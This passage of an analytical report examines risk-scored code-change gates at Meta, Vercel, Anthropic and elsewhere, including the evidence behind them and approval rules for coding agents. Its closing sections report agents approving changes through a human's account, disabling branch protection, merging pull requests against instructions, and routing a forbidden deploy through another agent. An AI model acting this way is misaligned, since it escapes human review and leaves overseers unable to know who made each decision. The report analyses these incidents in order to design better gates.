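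Incidents per released change therefore fell by about two-thirds (1 − 0.48 / 1.42 = 66%). The gate alone probably can't explain a fall that large. In the replay of past data, holding 27.3% of changes caught 60.8% of those that caused incidents, so holding 16% would catch fewer. Even if the gate caught 60.8% and no engineer overrode it, incidents per released change would fall by only 53% compared with having no gate (1 − 0.392 / 0.84), and the previous winter already had some restrictions.

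Something else therefore seems to have contributed. Meta may have improved its tests, engineers may have taken more care once they could see a score, or the previous winter may have been unusually bad. A year-on-year comparison can't separate these causes. It also can't show whether the gate prevented incidents or postponed them, because a faulty change held until the freeze ended could still cause an outage.

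Meta also reports that during a major partner event in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't give the number of incidents. In the 2024 test by Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of changes caused about four incidents per 10,000, so based on the score, one would expect few incidents.

### How RADAR approves changes without a reviewer

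Meta uses the score during a freeze to choose which changes must wait. It also uses the score in RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that Adams and colleagues described in May 2026, to help decide which changes need a human reviewer. Agents accounted for most of the growth in the number of changes at Meta, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. One agent tool, RACER, was adding about 3,000 changes a week to the shared code, 59% of them without human revisions. RACER works from runbooks, each a prepared prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.

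A change from a runbook goes through seven steps:

1. RADAR classifies the change by its source, which may be a person, a runbook, another AI tool, or a fixed transformation that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere.
2. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and code that requires additional reviews.
3. It checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days, which must show no incidents and few reverts or human rejections. It also applies a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes per runbook.
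4. It compares the change's risk score with a threshold.
5. A language model reads the edit. It must place every part in a safe category, such as formatting or added logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a large structural change sends the edit to a person.
6. Automated validation checks must pass.
7. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then enters the shared code.

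The threshold in the fourth step depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Changes that can qualify |
|---|---|
| runbook on Meta's approved list | safest 50% |
| other runbooks and AI bots | safest 20% |
| human author | safest 5%, by default |

Fixed transformations need no score, because engineers approve the transformation itself instead of each edit. When a person's change passes, they can release it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

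It makes sense for approved agent tasks to face a looser threshold than people do, because an approved runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record to judge it by, while a person's change could be almost anything. This assumes that the score ranks agents' changes correctly, which no published study has tested. Organisations within Meta can also set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score has effectively no influence, which leaves the decision mostly to the language model.

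### What RADAR's safety figures measure

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These ratios do not measure how much safety the gate adds, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. The 2024 test of the risk score suggests how large a gap selection alone can produce. The lower-scoring half of changes caused about 35 incidents and the other half about 270, a ratio of roughly one to eight, although nobody had used the new score to treat the two halves differently. RADAR also requires a good track record and a safe type of edit, so a large gap would appear even if its language model never found a fault that other checks had missed.

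The ratios also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not release. Human reviewers will have dealt with some of these, and authors may have abandoned others, which therefore couldn't cause incidents.

Meta did not assign changes to RADAR or to human reviewers at random, so the best evidence about skipping review is the experts' judgement, made in hindsight, that a human reviewer would have caught none of the incidents.

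Evidence about the threshold is even weaker. Meta relaxed it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, but they don't give separate revert or incident rates for before and after. Their ratios combine all 535,290 changes, so a rise after the threshold was relaxed might not show up in them. The newly eligible changes had higher risk scores by definition, and Meta may also have been adding sources and altering other rules at the time.

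The gain in speed is easier to believe. Median review time was 35% lower with RADAR than with human reviewers. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so this probably means changes with human reviewers took several times as long.

### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Companies can also use risk scores to direct more attention to the riskiest changes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% over five weeks. For about half of them, software recommended an additional reviewer who knew the code. If the change's author tried to release it without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer, a warning appeared,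 which the author could dismiss by giving a reason.

| Outcome | Difference with the new procedure |
|---|---|
| authors abandoned the change | +13.1% |
| final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| published versions of the change | +4.9% |
| time from first version to release | +0.45% |

All these differences were statistically significant. They are relative, so a 9.6% rise could mean going from 20% of changes to about 22%. The number of outright rejections did not change significantly. Reviewers seem to have persuaded authors to revise or drop their changes instead of rejecting the changes themselves.

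The trial shows that the procedure changed how people worked and took almost no extra time, but it is less clear whether it prevented incidents. The final scores came from a model, and developers had a reason to aim for a lower one because it let them release the change without the extra reviewer. Some will have made the code safer, while others may have altered whatever the model responded to, which includes the description of the change as well as the code. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not translate into fewer incidents.

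In the 2024 test, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, each group in the trial would have had around 70 incidents, enough to detect a halving but not a 10% fall. The published results compare the groups on comments, revisions and scores, but not on incidents.

A second trial, with 5,372 changes, compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. The new method gave more weight to people who had recently commented on the same code. Reviewers chosen this way wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes, but the number of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not differ significantly between the two methods.

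### Gates at other companies

The website host Vercel uses a simpler gate for one of its largest repositories. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, a language model reads the title, description and text of each change and labels it high-risk or low-risk. Changes to payments, security or infrastructure count as high-risk, while styling, documentation and refactoring count as low-risk. Whatever the label, a person must review any change that affects 100 or more files or a protected path.

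Vercel introduced the gate in stages. The model first labelled changes without affecting them, then gave engineers the reasons for its labels, and finally began to approve low-risk changes. Vercel also decided in advance to stop if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but there were too few reverts to reveal a small difference. Vercel's upper limit for the revert rate without review is 0.6%, about one and a half times the 0.39% in the reviewed group. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were less sure about.

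One change caused an incident that led to a rollback. The model had labelled it high-risk, but a human reviewer approved it. A correct warning helps little if the reviewer can't find the fault, as the cost rule in the previous section implies.

Vercel's model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the edited code, but the evidence of a silent break is outside that code. The model might flag the renamed field `cust` because billing involves payments. It would probably classify the same edit in a less sensitive service as low-risk refactoring, regardless of what depended on the field. Refactoring may not belong in the low-risk category, because it was also one of the riskier tasks for agents in the study by Ferdous and colleagues.

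Anthropic sorts its code by risk before any change arrives. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's AI model, Claude, writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Some codebases always require human approval. In others, several AI reviewers with narrow tasks examine each change, and people later check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Such a sample will contain more harmful changes than a random one of the same size. New AI reviewers can only comment at first, and the security team plants malicious changes to test whether the reviewers detect them.

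Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Clinton also cites Intercom, which makes customer service software and automatically approves 19% of its changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. As with Meta's winter freeze, a comparison over time can't show how much of this the gate caused.

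Amazon's Prime Video is at an earlier stage and still freezes all changes around live events such as football matches. Kurup and colleagues built their risk model to replace these freezes. They intend it to flag changes for a person to review rather than block them automatically. They chose a low threshold because missing a dangerous change is worse than an unnecessary review.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

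### Approval rules in coding agents

An agent can also do damage before it submits a change, for instance by running a command that deletes a live database, so coding agents have their own approval rules. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before it modifies files or runs commands, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where agents can run any command that begins with an entry on an approved list, but ordinarily need a person's approval for other commands.

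Such rules are common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what agents could access, and half required additional human review for high-risk changes.

A list of permitted actions allows or blocks changes by type, without predicting their impact. An agent that renames `cust` only edits a file, so a rule that allows file edits lets the rename through, however many services it breaks. A rule against deleting tables stops the agent every time, even when the table contains only test data. Lists are therefore better suited to irreversible actions than to edits that silently break other services. Amazon introduced a fixed rule of this kind after the dispute over Kiro, requiring peer review for access to production.

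Meta's score estimates the chance that a change will cause harm, Vercel's model classifies the type of change, and Anthropic's tiers depend on where the code is. None of these gates works by listing the downstream components that a change will break, so a company that wants an impact prediction would have to add it, for example in a hook. Some of Anthropic's customers already use hooks to enforce a security review, according to Clinton.

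GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from its AI reviewer can count towards the approvals a change needs before merging. The feature is off by default, and administrators can choose which file paths the reviewer may approve. If anyone adds a commit after the approval, GitHub cancels it.

An approval rule also has to distinguish agents from people. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined this problem at Bashi AI, a financial software start-up where Manji is the technical lead. From October 3, 2026, every change to the main branch needed approval from an account other than its author's. All 263 changes that followed, excluding routine bot updates, met this requirement. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji, and the records don't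 show whether Manji or the agent made the decision.

Agents at Bashi AI could also change the gate. Before October 3, they repeatedly switched off its enforcement to merge particular changes, usually under a recorded emergency procedure. In August, an agent merged two pull requests even though its instructions were to do research and take no action. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings.

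Anthropic had a similar experience with an agent that investigates incidents but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could write code to push the fix. A human review step stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, and not rely on the instructions given to it.
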